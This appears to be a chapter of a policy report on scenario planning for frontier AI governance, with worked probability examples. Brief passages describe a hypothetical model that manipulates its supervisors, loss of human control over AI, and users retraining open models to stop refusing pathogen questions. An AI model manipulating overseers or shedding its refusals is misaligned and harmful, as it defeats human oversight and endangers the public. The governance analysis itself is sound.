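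There are only a few such moves, they come from two companies, and most of the evidence for them is the companies' own account. A company may also restrain itself because it expects a law after the next election. But a president who opposes regulation should have weakened that motive, and these moves continued. Promises and conduct therefore need separate scores here too, because a writer who counts only promises will overestimate how closely private governance follows politics.

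### Pressure that did not come from Washington

Several other pressures changed during the same months. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI in August 2026, in the middle of the pauses. New US state laws were taking effect or awaiting their start dates. Developers faced lawsuits over harm and copyright, and the Federal Trade Commission had sent Anthropic an investigative demand.

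All of these depend on the state, even though the president and Congress refused new rules. A company might have paused because it feared a European fine or a Californian court, but its decision would look independent in a table that listed only events in Washington. There is therefore a much stronger case that companies acted independently of the federal government than of all governments. A writer whose state axis covers only the United States has to treat European pressure as an outside cause.

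California's SB 53 could also weaken Anthropic's voluntary policy without making the company any less careful. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept its own policy beside it. The legal document could gradually become the one that matters. That might be part of what happened in February 2026, although Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

Stock market listings are a private pressure, but their effect is just as hard to separate out. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, listed on 19 November and announced the training delay 11 days later. OpenAI was planning a listing too. A company that wants to sell shares has good reason to avoid another embarrassing accident and to tell investors and the public how careful it is. Either motive could produce a pause or a pledge in late 2026 without any threat of a law.

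### When companies ask for laws

Developers also influence the state, although sceptics usually assume that influence runs from the state to companies. The frontier safety policy began as Anthropic's own document in 2023, and two years later California made a version of it compulsory. The Accord might develop in the same way, since according to its text it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

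Developers also lobby for particular laws. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it came a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and that it followed a draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan. In November Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments and for testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wants the government to be able to halt development of a dangerous model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that US states could go further.

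This does not look like forestalling. A company that asks for a strict law either expects to benefit from it or thinks some law is coming and wants to shape it. OpenAI's support for only parts of the FRONTIER Act is consistent with both explanations.

Amodei's proposals on waiting periods suggest one way a developer could benefit from regulation. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, with an exemption for safety research. In the pausing game, a developer would behave this way if it wanted to go slower but would fall too far behind by doing so alone. A law that also bound its competitors would make a longer wait much less of a disadvantage. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

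OpenAI's support for the audits also has less generous explanations. An established developer can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can, and supporting a law carries little risk while Congress is unlikely to pass it. Now that the midterms have made a bill more plausible, developers' support will be a better test of what they want. If OpenAI still backs the audits as a vote approaches, and does not try to weaken them, its position will be harder to dismiss as public relations.

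Because companies lobby, what the episode table records as "state pressure up" is sometimes partly their own work. When a developer helps write a bill and then adopts its main provisions early, private governance appears to follow the bill, although both result from the developer's plans.

### How much seven episodes can prove

If a scorer reads every doubtful case in the sceptic's favour, threats count as state pressure, federal action outweighs California's, and the White House's role in the Accord counts as a rise in that pressure. On this scoring, state pressure rose in five episodes and fell in two, while private governance rose in six and fell in one. The two moved in the same direction in six of the seven episodes.

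These matches support the sceptic less than they appear to, because private governance rose nearly every time and most of them would have appeared whatever the state did. The result depends on the one fall, Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which came when federal pressure was low. State pressure fell in two of the seven episodes, so a fall placed at random would have coincided with one of them about 29 per cent of the time, and chance could easily explain the match.

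Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety during this period, so a state score based only on federal statutes would stay flat while private governance rose and fell. State pressure and private governance would then look independent, but only because the score leaves out executive orders and threats.

The seven episodes are also not independent of each other. The Seoul commitments built on those of 2023, and the December meeting set dates for promises made in September. The table includes only notable events, so it leaves out any month in which legislators threatened a law and companies did nothing, and any in which a company tightened its rules without announcing it.

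The record is still evidence against the claim that private governance always falls when state pressure falls, because developers published new policies and activated expensive safeguards in the months after Order 14110 was revoked. A sceptic can defend the claim by pointing to Seoul, Brussels or a long delay, but must then accept that private governance can stay strong for a year or more after a government withdraws. The record does not show how closely private governance and state pressure are linked, or whether the link would hold under a different president or after a worse accident.

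The next Congress may provide a cleaner test. If the FRONTIER Act fails and the threat of a law fades, the six companies will have to decide whether to keep paying for auditors with real access to their systems. If they let the contracts lapse or narrow the audits, they would repeat what Héritier and Eckert found in European industry, where control weakened once companies had averted a law. The sceptic would find it much harder to explain audits that continued for several years and sometimes delayed a profitable model.

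## Building the two mixed worlds

Nobody will know for some years whether AI companies will keep paying for audits once the threat of a law has gone, but a scenario writer can work out what would follow either way. The two mixed worlds are one with strong private rules and a weak state, and one with a strong state and companies that do no more than it requires. Each needs a believable cause, somebody in charge and an ending. If a writer can't supply these for a story that runs from the end of 2026 to 2030, a separate axis would only add worlds that nobody can use.

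### A weak state and strong private rules

This scenario requires weak government, but SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are already in force in 2026, so governments would have to undo or neglect their own laws. Suppose that in 2027 Congress overrides the US state laws on AI and fails to agree on a replacement, while the European Commission, keen to attract investment, never fines a developer. AI agents keep breaking into other companies' systems, and the victims sue. Banks and hospitals stop buying from developers that can't prove they test their models. The lawsuits and lost sales give developers a financial reason for restraint, even without the threat of a new law.

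One possible result is a club in which the large American developers agree on a set of tests and let a shared team of inspectors work inside each company. If a member skips a test, the members that own data centres stop hosting its newest model. Antitrust authorities would have to permit this.

Insurers could also take the lead. Large customers insist that developers carry liability insurance. The developers can't buy enough of it, so they set up a mutual insurer that covers them all. Its engineers inspect each model before the mutual covers it.

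Or one company pulls so far ahead that most other businesses build their products on its models. Its terms of use then work almost like a law for everyone who depends on those models.

| Version | Who writes the rules? | Who checks? | Who punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' club | The members together | Shared inspectors | Members that own data centres |
| Insurer-led | The mutual's underwriters | The mutual's engineers | The mutual, by charging more or refusing cover |
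| One dominant company | The company | The company | The company, but only its customers |

In the club, power lies with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the data centres and could use a safety penalty to hurt a competitor. Under the mutual, underwriters share power with judges, because how much insurers worry depends on the size of court awards. The mutual would mostly address harms that lead to claims, such as data leaks and damaged systems, and would do little about catastrophes too large to insure.

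The dominant company is a doubtful case of strong private governance because nobody governs the company itself, even though it sets strict rules for its customers. It might score only 1 on the 0 to 4 scale for safety policies. If the company were Anthropic, its promise to delay a highly capable model when it is clearly ahead would at least apply, but if the board rewrote that promise, no competitor would be close enough to object effectively.

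### What private bodies could control

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways of governing AI systems while people are using them, such as filtering a model's answers or checking customers' identities. It rates how useful each would be in four scenarios that differ in who holds authority. Three of the scenarios are relevant to the mixed worlds: regulation by a single country, self-regulation by industry, and control by the cloud platforms through which customers reach many models.

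| Rating | Meaning | National regulation | Self-regulation | Cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | A central tool | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Supporting | Adds protection but is not the main tool | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Irrelevant | Those in charge cannot make it useful | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Blocked | The scenario rules out something it needs | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rates self-regulation the weakest of the four scenarios, mainly because a voluntary body can bind only its members. Six of the seven national levers drop to "supporting": counting usage, checking identities, licensing each deployment, filtering answers, limiting the rate of requests and switching a model off. The major vendors already do these things, so a pledge would make their practice official but would not bind any company that refused to sign. The seventh lever, keeping an AI service within particular countries, becomes irrelevant because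 an industry body cannot draw or enforce borders.

The gap between seven levers and one therefore comes mostly from a difference in authority. An off-switch is the same software whether a regulator or a club orders its use. A club that covered every commercial provider and could punish them would narrow the gap considerably, although Ansari gives no rating for such a club.

The single lever is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic displays this reasoning, OpenAI provides only summaries, and Google attaches a cryptographic signature. Ansari argues that it would be hard to write a statute that fits such different designs, but that companies could agree on a common design. They could abandon it just as freely, so this lever depends on whether the club can hold its members to an agreement.

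The three blocked tools would all help an outsider verify what a company is running:

- a signed report from secure hardware identifying the model that is answering
- a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer
- a hardware-backed certificate recording the work behind each answer

Each of the three tools needs a trusted third party to check it, and Ansari defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier. Ansari acknowledges that this is a choice of definition, and that an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could earn higher ratings. Private governance includes outside auditors, so the blocks should not count against it. But removing them would make little difference at first. Even for a national regulator, one of the three tools is supporting and the other two are irrelevant, because the proofs and certificates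 are not ready for commercial use.

Cloud platforms have more ways to intervene than the state because they can act on every request they process. Google, for instance, scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models on its platform for child sexual abuse, separately from Anthropic's own filters. For some of the most capable models, it also keeps prompts and answers for 60 days. A cloud company sets such conditions, checks compliance and can cut off a customer, so the conditions count as private governance unless a public authority can punish breaches. These powers make data centre owners the most plausible enforcers for a developers' club.

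Ansari assigned the scenario ratings alone. A second rater checked a sample of seven tools, but only on how close each was to practical use. The ratings cover who could use a tool, not how well it would work, and they leave out model training. A club might therefore control AI products quite well and still fail to slow the race to build more powerful ones.

### Who escapes the private rules

Companies outside the club can ignore its rules. A Chinese developer that sells through its own data centres needs nothing from the members, and neither does an American start-up with its own investors and computers. The club can refuse to do business with them, but this hurts only companies that want to do business with its members.

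Users of openly released models are even harder to reach. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Suppose a club member's model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. The user can download an open model, retrain it to stop refusing, and ask again on a private machine. The question doesn't pass through a platform, and nobody else can switch the model off. If open models are a year behind the club's, the club's safeguard delays this user by about a year.

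Ansari thinks this gap is growing, because open models are approaching the abilities of the leading closed ones. Governments have the same difficulty once somebody has published the weights. But a legislature can ban developers in its territory from publishing dangerous models, while a club can ban only its members from doing so.

### How private control might end

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Light-Touch" trajectory that resembles this world, in which governments interfere little and chief executives or boards stay in charge. Barnett and Scher think this arrangement cannot last, because governments will step in once AI affects national security, for example by helping to design new weapons. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want countries to build the means to halt AI development.

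Barnett and Scher sketch three ways it might end without catastrophe. An American company or its government could gain a decisive military lead and impose controls on everyone else. Defensive technology could improve fast enough to block AI-assisted attacks. Or countries could agree on limits and monitor one another. They consider all three unreliable, partly because each works only if the technical problem of making advanced AI safe is fairly easy.

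Light-Touch is broader than the private mixed world. It specifies that the state does little but leaves open how much companies restrain themselves, so it covers both a strict club and a free-for-all. Barnett and Scher list racing between companies among Light-Touch's drawbacks and ask how companies might reduce it without government help. An effective club would be one way, but it would do less to address their worry that foreign spies will steal models from companies unable to protect them.

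Their claim that governments will step in is persuasive over decades but less so over four years. As they acknowledge, a government might help companies protect their secrets and otherwise leave the chief executives in control. The private world could therefore last until 2030. After that, it would probably end either when a government made the club's rules mandatory, as California did with safety policies, or when one member decided that winning was worth the penalty.

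Three early signs would suggest that the world was moving this way:

- A cloud company, insurer or industry body cuts off a frontier developer over a broken safety rule, and the developer changes what it does.
- Congress overrides the US state laws without replacing them, yet developers keep paying for outside audits.
- Large customers begin to require audits or insurance in contracts where no law asks for either.

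### A strong state and weak private rules

In the opposite story, an AI-assisted attack shuts down a regional power grid in 2027, and Congress passes a strict licensing law by a veto-proof margin. Companies then wind down their voluntary programmes, which weakens private rules even though nobody has attacked them. Their lawyers warn that a regulator could call any public promise beyond the law deceptive, and their investors ask why the company should pay for safety work that its competitors skip.

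The most ordinary version of this world has detailed regulation and minimal compliance. Legislators and regulators hold the power, and they can use all seven of Ansari's national levers. Companies run only the tests on the official list. Suppose the list covers biological weapons and hacking, and a new model is unusually good at manipulating the employees who supervise it. No one tests for that because the law doesn't mention it, though a developer with a strong safety policy of its own might have.

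The state could instead build the technology itself. In the "US National Project" that Barnett and Scher describe, the American government races to develop advanced AI and to keep it from rivals and terrorists. It might nationalise existing developers, start its own project or partner with companies. Officials would then make the decisions that company boards make now. The historical comparisons are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took about half a per cent of American GDP in their peak years.

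Company safety policies could easily disappear in such a project. Barnett and Scher ask which of the companies' practices it should inherit, including their safety teams, tests and commitments to act if a model proves dangerous. Someone would have to carry these over deliberately, because a company board's promises do not bind military commanders.

A state-run project is not necessarily well governed, either. An official can order a training run without any rule limiting what the model may do. In aviation, by contrast, airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. Ansari warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress accident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A national project would belong in the strong-state world only if another public body could inspect and stop it. Otherwise both kinds of governance would be weak, however powerful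 the state had become.

### When the state overrides a company's limits

A government can also weaken a private rule without writing a public one. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

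In March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to keep the company's products out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one of the cases in August, when a federal court in California found that one of the laws did not support the designation. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

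On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the law in this case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority therefore did not require hostile intent and found it sufficient that the way Anthropic trained its model, Claude, could constrain military operations. It also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

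Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports evidence that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and that the company had called a possible operation a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The court asked only whether this fear was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

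The department has a fair case for choosing another supplier, because voters can remove a government for how it uses force but can't remove a company's board. But the designation doesn't limit autonomous weapons or surveillance, so it should not raise a score for state governance of AI risks, even though it is a rule that a public authority can enforce.

The larger effect may be on other developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that agencies could now use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. A company hoping for military contracts has a reason to drop such restrictions before being asked to.

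The dispute also counts against the sceptic's view that private rules only follow state pressure. The state pressed for weaker rules, and Anthropic kept its limits and lost business. But this is only one case, and the limits concern how a customer uses a model, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would pause the development of a dangerous model.

### Whether China fits

China looks like an existing example of the strong-state world. Since August 2023 it has required providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Three of the four developers without a published safety policy in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index are Chinese.

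*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) observes that China's AI rules mainly address content and security. A provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. A recommended national standard from 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, in areas such as content, commercial fairness and individual rights. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make safety policies compulsory for frontier developers.

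Private governance is also stronger than the missing policies suggest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. That month the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for developers. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results.

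A state-backed industry alliance organised the 2024 promises, but they are voluntary and so count as private governance, though promises without published tests score low. China therefore fits the strong-state world well for political content but rather poorly for catastrophic risk, where both kinds of governance look limited. A writer who gives a country one score for state governance should say which dangers it covers.

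### What the state cannot see

A regulator that examines models before release will miss those that a company uses only for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this use internal deployment. They expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, where they can take over some of the work of AI researchers. Because this helps the leading company build its next model faster, that company may prefer to keep its best models to itself.

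Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for research and releases it in September. Under a law that requires an assessment only before release, the developer can use the model for eight months without one, or indefinitely if it never releases the model. By September the model may have helped design its successor, and any flaw in its work could already have spread.

Officials may have legal authority over models used only inside a company, but they cannot ask about a model they don't know exists. Stix and colleagues studied more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use. China's 2023 rules, by contrast, apply to public-facing services, so a model that a company uses only for research seems to fall outside them.

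Weak private governance does the most damage here, because a company's own staff are the first people able to notice a problem. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build the next one applies to this period. A company that did only what a release law required would not wait. Stix and colleagues urge developers to extend their safety policies to internal use, restrict access to the most capable systems and set up an internal oversight board. They also suggest that companies tell the government about these systems in exchange for help with energy and security.

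A state-run project would partly solve this, since officials would work inside it. But secrecy could then keep legislators, courts and the public from learning what the officials knew.

### How state control might end

Detailed regulation would probably come under the most pressure after an accident that the official tests had failed to predict. The legislature might respond only by adding another test, or it might conclude that regulators can't anticipate every danger and require companies to look for new ones themselves. If companies then rebuilt their safety teams and used them well, both kinds of governance would be strong.

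A national project could fail in more dramatic ways. Barnett and Scher list seven, including a rival country overtaking the United States, war, loss of control over the AI and an authoritarian seizure of power. They hope that such a project would recognise the danger and switch to enforcing a halt. They rate its risks very differently from those of Light-Touch.

| Risk | Light-Touch | US National Project |
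|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or others misuse AI | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in | Medium | High |

Two researchers who oppose both trajectories judge that the project reduces misuse, because fewer people can obtain the technology, but gives rivals more reason to attack and leaders more power to abuse. Neither trajectory matches a mixed world exactly, but a planner worried about terrorism would still prepare quite differently from one worried about war.

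The early signs of this world would include:

- A developer withdraws its voluntary safety policy and keeps only the document that the law requires.
- A regulator stops a model that the developer's own policy would have allowed.
- Other AI suppliers give up limits on military or police use to keep government contracts.

### When company and state power fuse

This assumes that a writer can tell companies and the state apart. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that digital technology might end sovereign states' nearly 400-year dominance of world affairs. He wrote that technology companies could displace governments as the main rulers of a global digital order, states could regain control of a divided internet during a technological cold war, or state dominance could give way to a new order led by technology firms.

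By 2025 Bremmer no longer thought that either governments or technology companies were simply winning. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he describes a "fusion" of state and technological power. In the United States, a few technology leaders shape public policy while depending on the government's support. In China, companies serve the Communist Party's goals. If he is right, a world of strong companies and a weak state may be as unrealistic as its opposite.

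In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) also reject the idea that states and AI companies are in a simple contest. They identify four modes, in which either side's actions can strengthen or weaken the other, and illustrate each with a case. They define power as the ability of either side to influence, constrain or enable what the other does.

Governance is narrower than power. It consists of rules, and it is strong when those rules bind the people who build and use AI. In Bremmer's example, Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion, and Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Musk had enormous power over the war, but Bremmer describes a personal decision, not a rule that anyone else could check or enforce. The same distinction can separate Singh and Reuel's four cases.

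| Mode | Case | Effect on governance |
|---|---|---|
| The state strengthens companies | The Trump administration revokes a safety order and backs Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure | Revoking the order weakens state governance; the investment adds no rule of either kind |
| The state weakens companies | The European Union regulates AI and large online platforms | State governance becomes stronger |
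| A company strengthens the state | DeepSeek censors political topics to comply with Chinese rules | State rules on content bind the company |
| A company weakens the state | Russian operators use Meta's platforms to influence American voters | No new rule of either kind |

Power can therefore shift a long way while both governance scores stay the same. Two countries could have equally close ties between officials and AI companies even if only one had independent auditors, so this fusion does not by itself make the mixed worlds impossible.

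Fusing company and state power makes the mixed worlds harder to sustain, because strong rules need someone willing to enforce them. Bremmer points out that Musk held sweeping authority over the federal government while controlling his own companies, including xAI. If the head of an AI company can choose or dismiss the officials who inspect it, a strict law may not constrain that company. A private auditor is also vulnerable if the government can ruin it for criticising a favoured developer. Complete fusion would probably leave both state regulation and industry self-governance weak, whatever the written rules required.

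The United States had not reached that point in 2026. The government tried to punish Anthropic for keeping its limits, Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results. A writer can look for more conflicts of this kind. If regulators never rule against favoured companies, and those companies never refuse the government anything, the two axes probably no longer measure separate things.

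## Deciding whether to add the axis, with a worked example

A believable story about a mixed world is not enough reason to include it. The world might be too unlikely, or a planner might do the same thing in it as in the other worlds. A writer can check both points with a few probabilities and payoffs.

The probabilities only help the writer choose the axes, so they needn't appear in the finished scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than treating them as point estimates to optimise around.

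### Two sets of probabilities

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a planner thinks state governance has a 0.4 chance of being strong in 2030. Private governance has a 0.75 chance of being strong if state governance is strong, and a one-third chance if state governance is weak. Multiplying these probabilities gives the first column of the table. For instance, the chance that both are strong is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

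The second column is for a planner who agrees with the sceptic that private governance follows the state. This planner also puts the chance of a strong state at 0.4, but puts the chance of strong private governance at 0.95 if the state is strong and 0.05 if it is weak.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| State only | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Private only | 0.20 | 0.03 |
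| Neither | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Two mixed worlds together | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Uncertainty about private governance removed by knowing the state | 12% | 71% |

For two factors that are each either strong or weak, the correlation is

(both × neither − state only × private only) ÷ √(*s*(1 − *s*) × *p*(1 − *p*))

where *s* and *p* are now the overall chances of strong state and strong private governance. In the first case *p* is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.5, so the correlation is (0.12 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.24 × 0.25), or about 0.41.

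The last row uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A factor with chance *q* of being strong has an entropy of −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits. This is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. In the first case, private governance starts at 1 bit. Learning that the state is strong leaves 0.81 bits, and learning that it is weak leaves 0.92. The weighted average is about 0.88, so knowing whether the state is strong removes about 12 per cent of the uncertainty.

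A correlation of 0.41 leaves nearly all the uncertainty in place, but forecasters rarely find a single fact that removes much more. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the same measure to find out learning about which events would most reduce forecasters' uncertainty about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked eight "superforecasters", generalists with excellent track records. The answer to the most informative question in their main comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths, would on average remove about 6 per cent of a forecaster's uncertainty. The comparison with the correlation here is rough, because extinction is a much less likely event than strong private governance.

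The third test for a new axis was whether the state axis already determines the private one. It is far from doing so in the first case but nearly does in the second.

### What it is worth to tell the worlds apart

The planner also needs a decision that depends on the answer. Suppose an official can adopt only one of two policies. One builds public testing capacity, meaning government staff and laboratories that can examine AI models. The other gives legal protection to joint safety work, so that developers can agree on safety measures without breaking antitrust law. The payoffs are again illustrative.

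| World | Public testing capacity | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 6 | 6 |
| State only | 7 | 2 |
| Private only | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 5 | 1 |

Legal protection helps most where developers want to restrain one another and the state has left them to do it. It helps little where developers don't want to. Public testing is most useful where the state has strong rules and companies do only what those rules require.

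In the first case, public testing has an expected payoff of 0.30 × 6 + 0.10 × 7 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.40 × 5 = 5.1, compared with 4.0 for legal protection. An official who can't tell the worlds apart should therefore build testing capacity. An official who knew which world was coming would choose the better policy in each and expect 6.1, so telling the worlds apart is worth 1.0. In the second case, the expected payoff is 5.51 with this knowledge and 5.36 without it, a difference of only 0.15.

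The whole gain comes from the private-only world, where legal protection is better than public testing by 5. In every other world, public testing is at least as good. The gain is therefore 5 times the chance of the private-only world, 0.20 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Knowing only whether the state is strong would be worth nothing, because the official would build testing capacity either way.

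This also shows that the chance of strong private governance under a weak state needs the most justification. The first case sets it at one third, which makes the private-only world twice as likely as the state-only world. The history of the chemical and nuclear industries suggests the opposite, since private rules seem harder to sustain when the state is weak. Someone persuaded by that history might lower the chance to 0.1, and the gain would then fall from 1.0 to 0.3.

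These gains are upper limits because nobody will know for certain which world is coming. Suppose instead that the official watches a set of indicators that are right about private governance 80 per cent of the time. The indicators are worth 0.38 in the first case and nothing in the second, because there the private-only world remains so unlikely that the official should build testing capacity even when they point to strong private governance.

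The calculation has two other weaknesses. It treats the probability of each world as fixed, but legal protection might make strong private governance more likely, and a writer who believes this should add the benefit to that policy's payoff. It also gives little weight to unlikely worlds, which may be the ones a government most needs to prepare for. For this reason, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) chooses scenarios for their variety instead of their likelihood. It points out that influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the country had not prepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

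High enough stakes can make up for a low probability. In the second case, the wrong policy in the private-only world would have to lose about 33 points instead of 5 for the gain to reach 1.0. A writer who thinks the stakes are that high could include the private-only world as a shock for planners to rehearse, which takes less work than adding an axis to every scenario.

### Four designs and their costs

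Each new two-valued axis doubles the number of scenarios and the work of assessing them. Mengesha and colleagues used three such axes, which gave eight scenarios for each of four kinds of AI threat, and set out to judge how useful government capabilities would be in each scenario. They listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, because they ran out of working hours. Rating all 65 for every combination of threat and scenario would take 2,080 ratings, and a fourth axis would raise that to 4,160.

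Adding the axis at most doubles the number of scenarios, and the increase is smaller if some combinations are impossible. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates scenarios from a starting position and a list of possible events. For conflicts among six countries, there were 32,768 combinations of wars, but only eight were reachable within five events. Governance has fewer combinations to rule out, because all four of its worlds are possible. Workshops usually produce only three to five narratives, so a new axis may push out another difference that readers need to see.

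The table compares designs for a scenario set that already has one axis with two values, such as AI capability. As before, the gain is the improvement over choosing one policy for every world.

| Design | Combinations | Gain, first case | Gain, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis for the state | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One axis for overall strength: low, middle, high | 6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Private governance as a branch where the state is weak | 6 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
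| Two axes | 8 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Axes for the state, developers, insurers and investors | 32 | Needs more probabilities | Needs more probabilities |

A single governance axis is enough when experts agree that private governance follows the state, or when the planner would do the same thing whatever companies did. The second condition may be common. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for choosing between capabilities. The pilot has too few ratings to rely on, but an official deciding only whether to invest in capabilities like these may not need the extra scenarios that a second axis adds.

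A writer who keeps one axis should still say in each scenario who makes the rules. Otherwise every scenario can end up with the same unstated assumption. Mengesha and colleagues give an American example in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities drawn from them was also skewed toward terrorism.

The branch suits planners who care about private governance mainly as a substitute for the state. The writer tells one story for a strong state and two for a weak one. In the example, this achieves the full gain with two fewer combinations than a second axis. The branch would do worse if private governance also changed the best policy under a strong state. If legal protection were worth 8 instead of 6 where both kinds of governance are strong, the official would want to distinguish that world from the one where only the state is strong, and the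 branch would gain 0.5 less than two full axes.

Two axes are worth using when both mixed worlds are plausible and each would lead to a different decision. For example, a regulator deciding how much to rely on companies' own tests needs one scenario with a strong state and careful companies, and another with a strong state and careless ones.

Separate axes for developers, insurers and investors would be too many for almost any set of written scenarios. The writer can instead score each group within the existing scenarios, which adds text and research but no new combinations. This is worth doing when the groups are likely to move in different directions, or when the readers are insurers or investors, since a combined score would hide the part they control.

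### Asking experts for the probabilities

Experts can't give useful probabilities until they know what "strong" means. In their survey on AI risks, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to imagine a world with "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations. They kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that, as a result, experts may have pictured different policies.

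The measures for safety policies and state rules can define the poles more precisely. Private governance might count as strong if, at the end of 2030, every developer at or near the frontier scores at least 2 on the 0 to 4 scale for safety policies and at least one scores 3. State governance might count as strong if a public authority can stop each of those developers from releasing a dangerous model and has used such a power at least once. Anything less counts as weak, so that the four worlds cover every outcome. Other thresholds could also be reasonable, but changing them will change the probabilities, sometimes by a lot.

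The writer then asks each expert for three numbers:

- the chance that state governance is strong
- the chance that private governance is strong if state governance is
- the chance that private governance is strong if state governance is weak

McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees how much an event would change their view of AI risk, and later regretted not asking how likely the event was. They also asked superforecasters for the chance of whole combinations, such as two events happening and two others not. A writer can ask about combinations too, to check whether an expert's answers are consistent. An expert who answers 0.4 and 0.75 has implied a 0.30 chance (0.4 × 0.75) that both kinds of governance are strong. If the same expert gives 0.15 when asked directly for the chance that both are strong, at least one of the answers needs revising.

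*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a suitable procedure. Experts first make their estimates alone, so that the most confident speaker doesn't determine everyone's estimate, and then discuss them. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They also do short calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion.

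According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, experts who know both a risk domain and AI development are rare and expensive to consult. The private axis probably makes them harder to find, since few people understand AI companies, insurance and regulation equally well. A panel could include a specialist in each and let them correct one another. The workshop's participants also considered generalist forecasters, who may lack the technical knowledge, and language models that simulate experts. The models' estimates have sometimes matched human ones closely, but one of the methods was designed for structured tasks such as clinical classification, which are much less ambiguous than forecasting corporate self-restraint.

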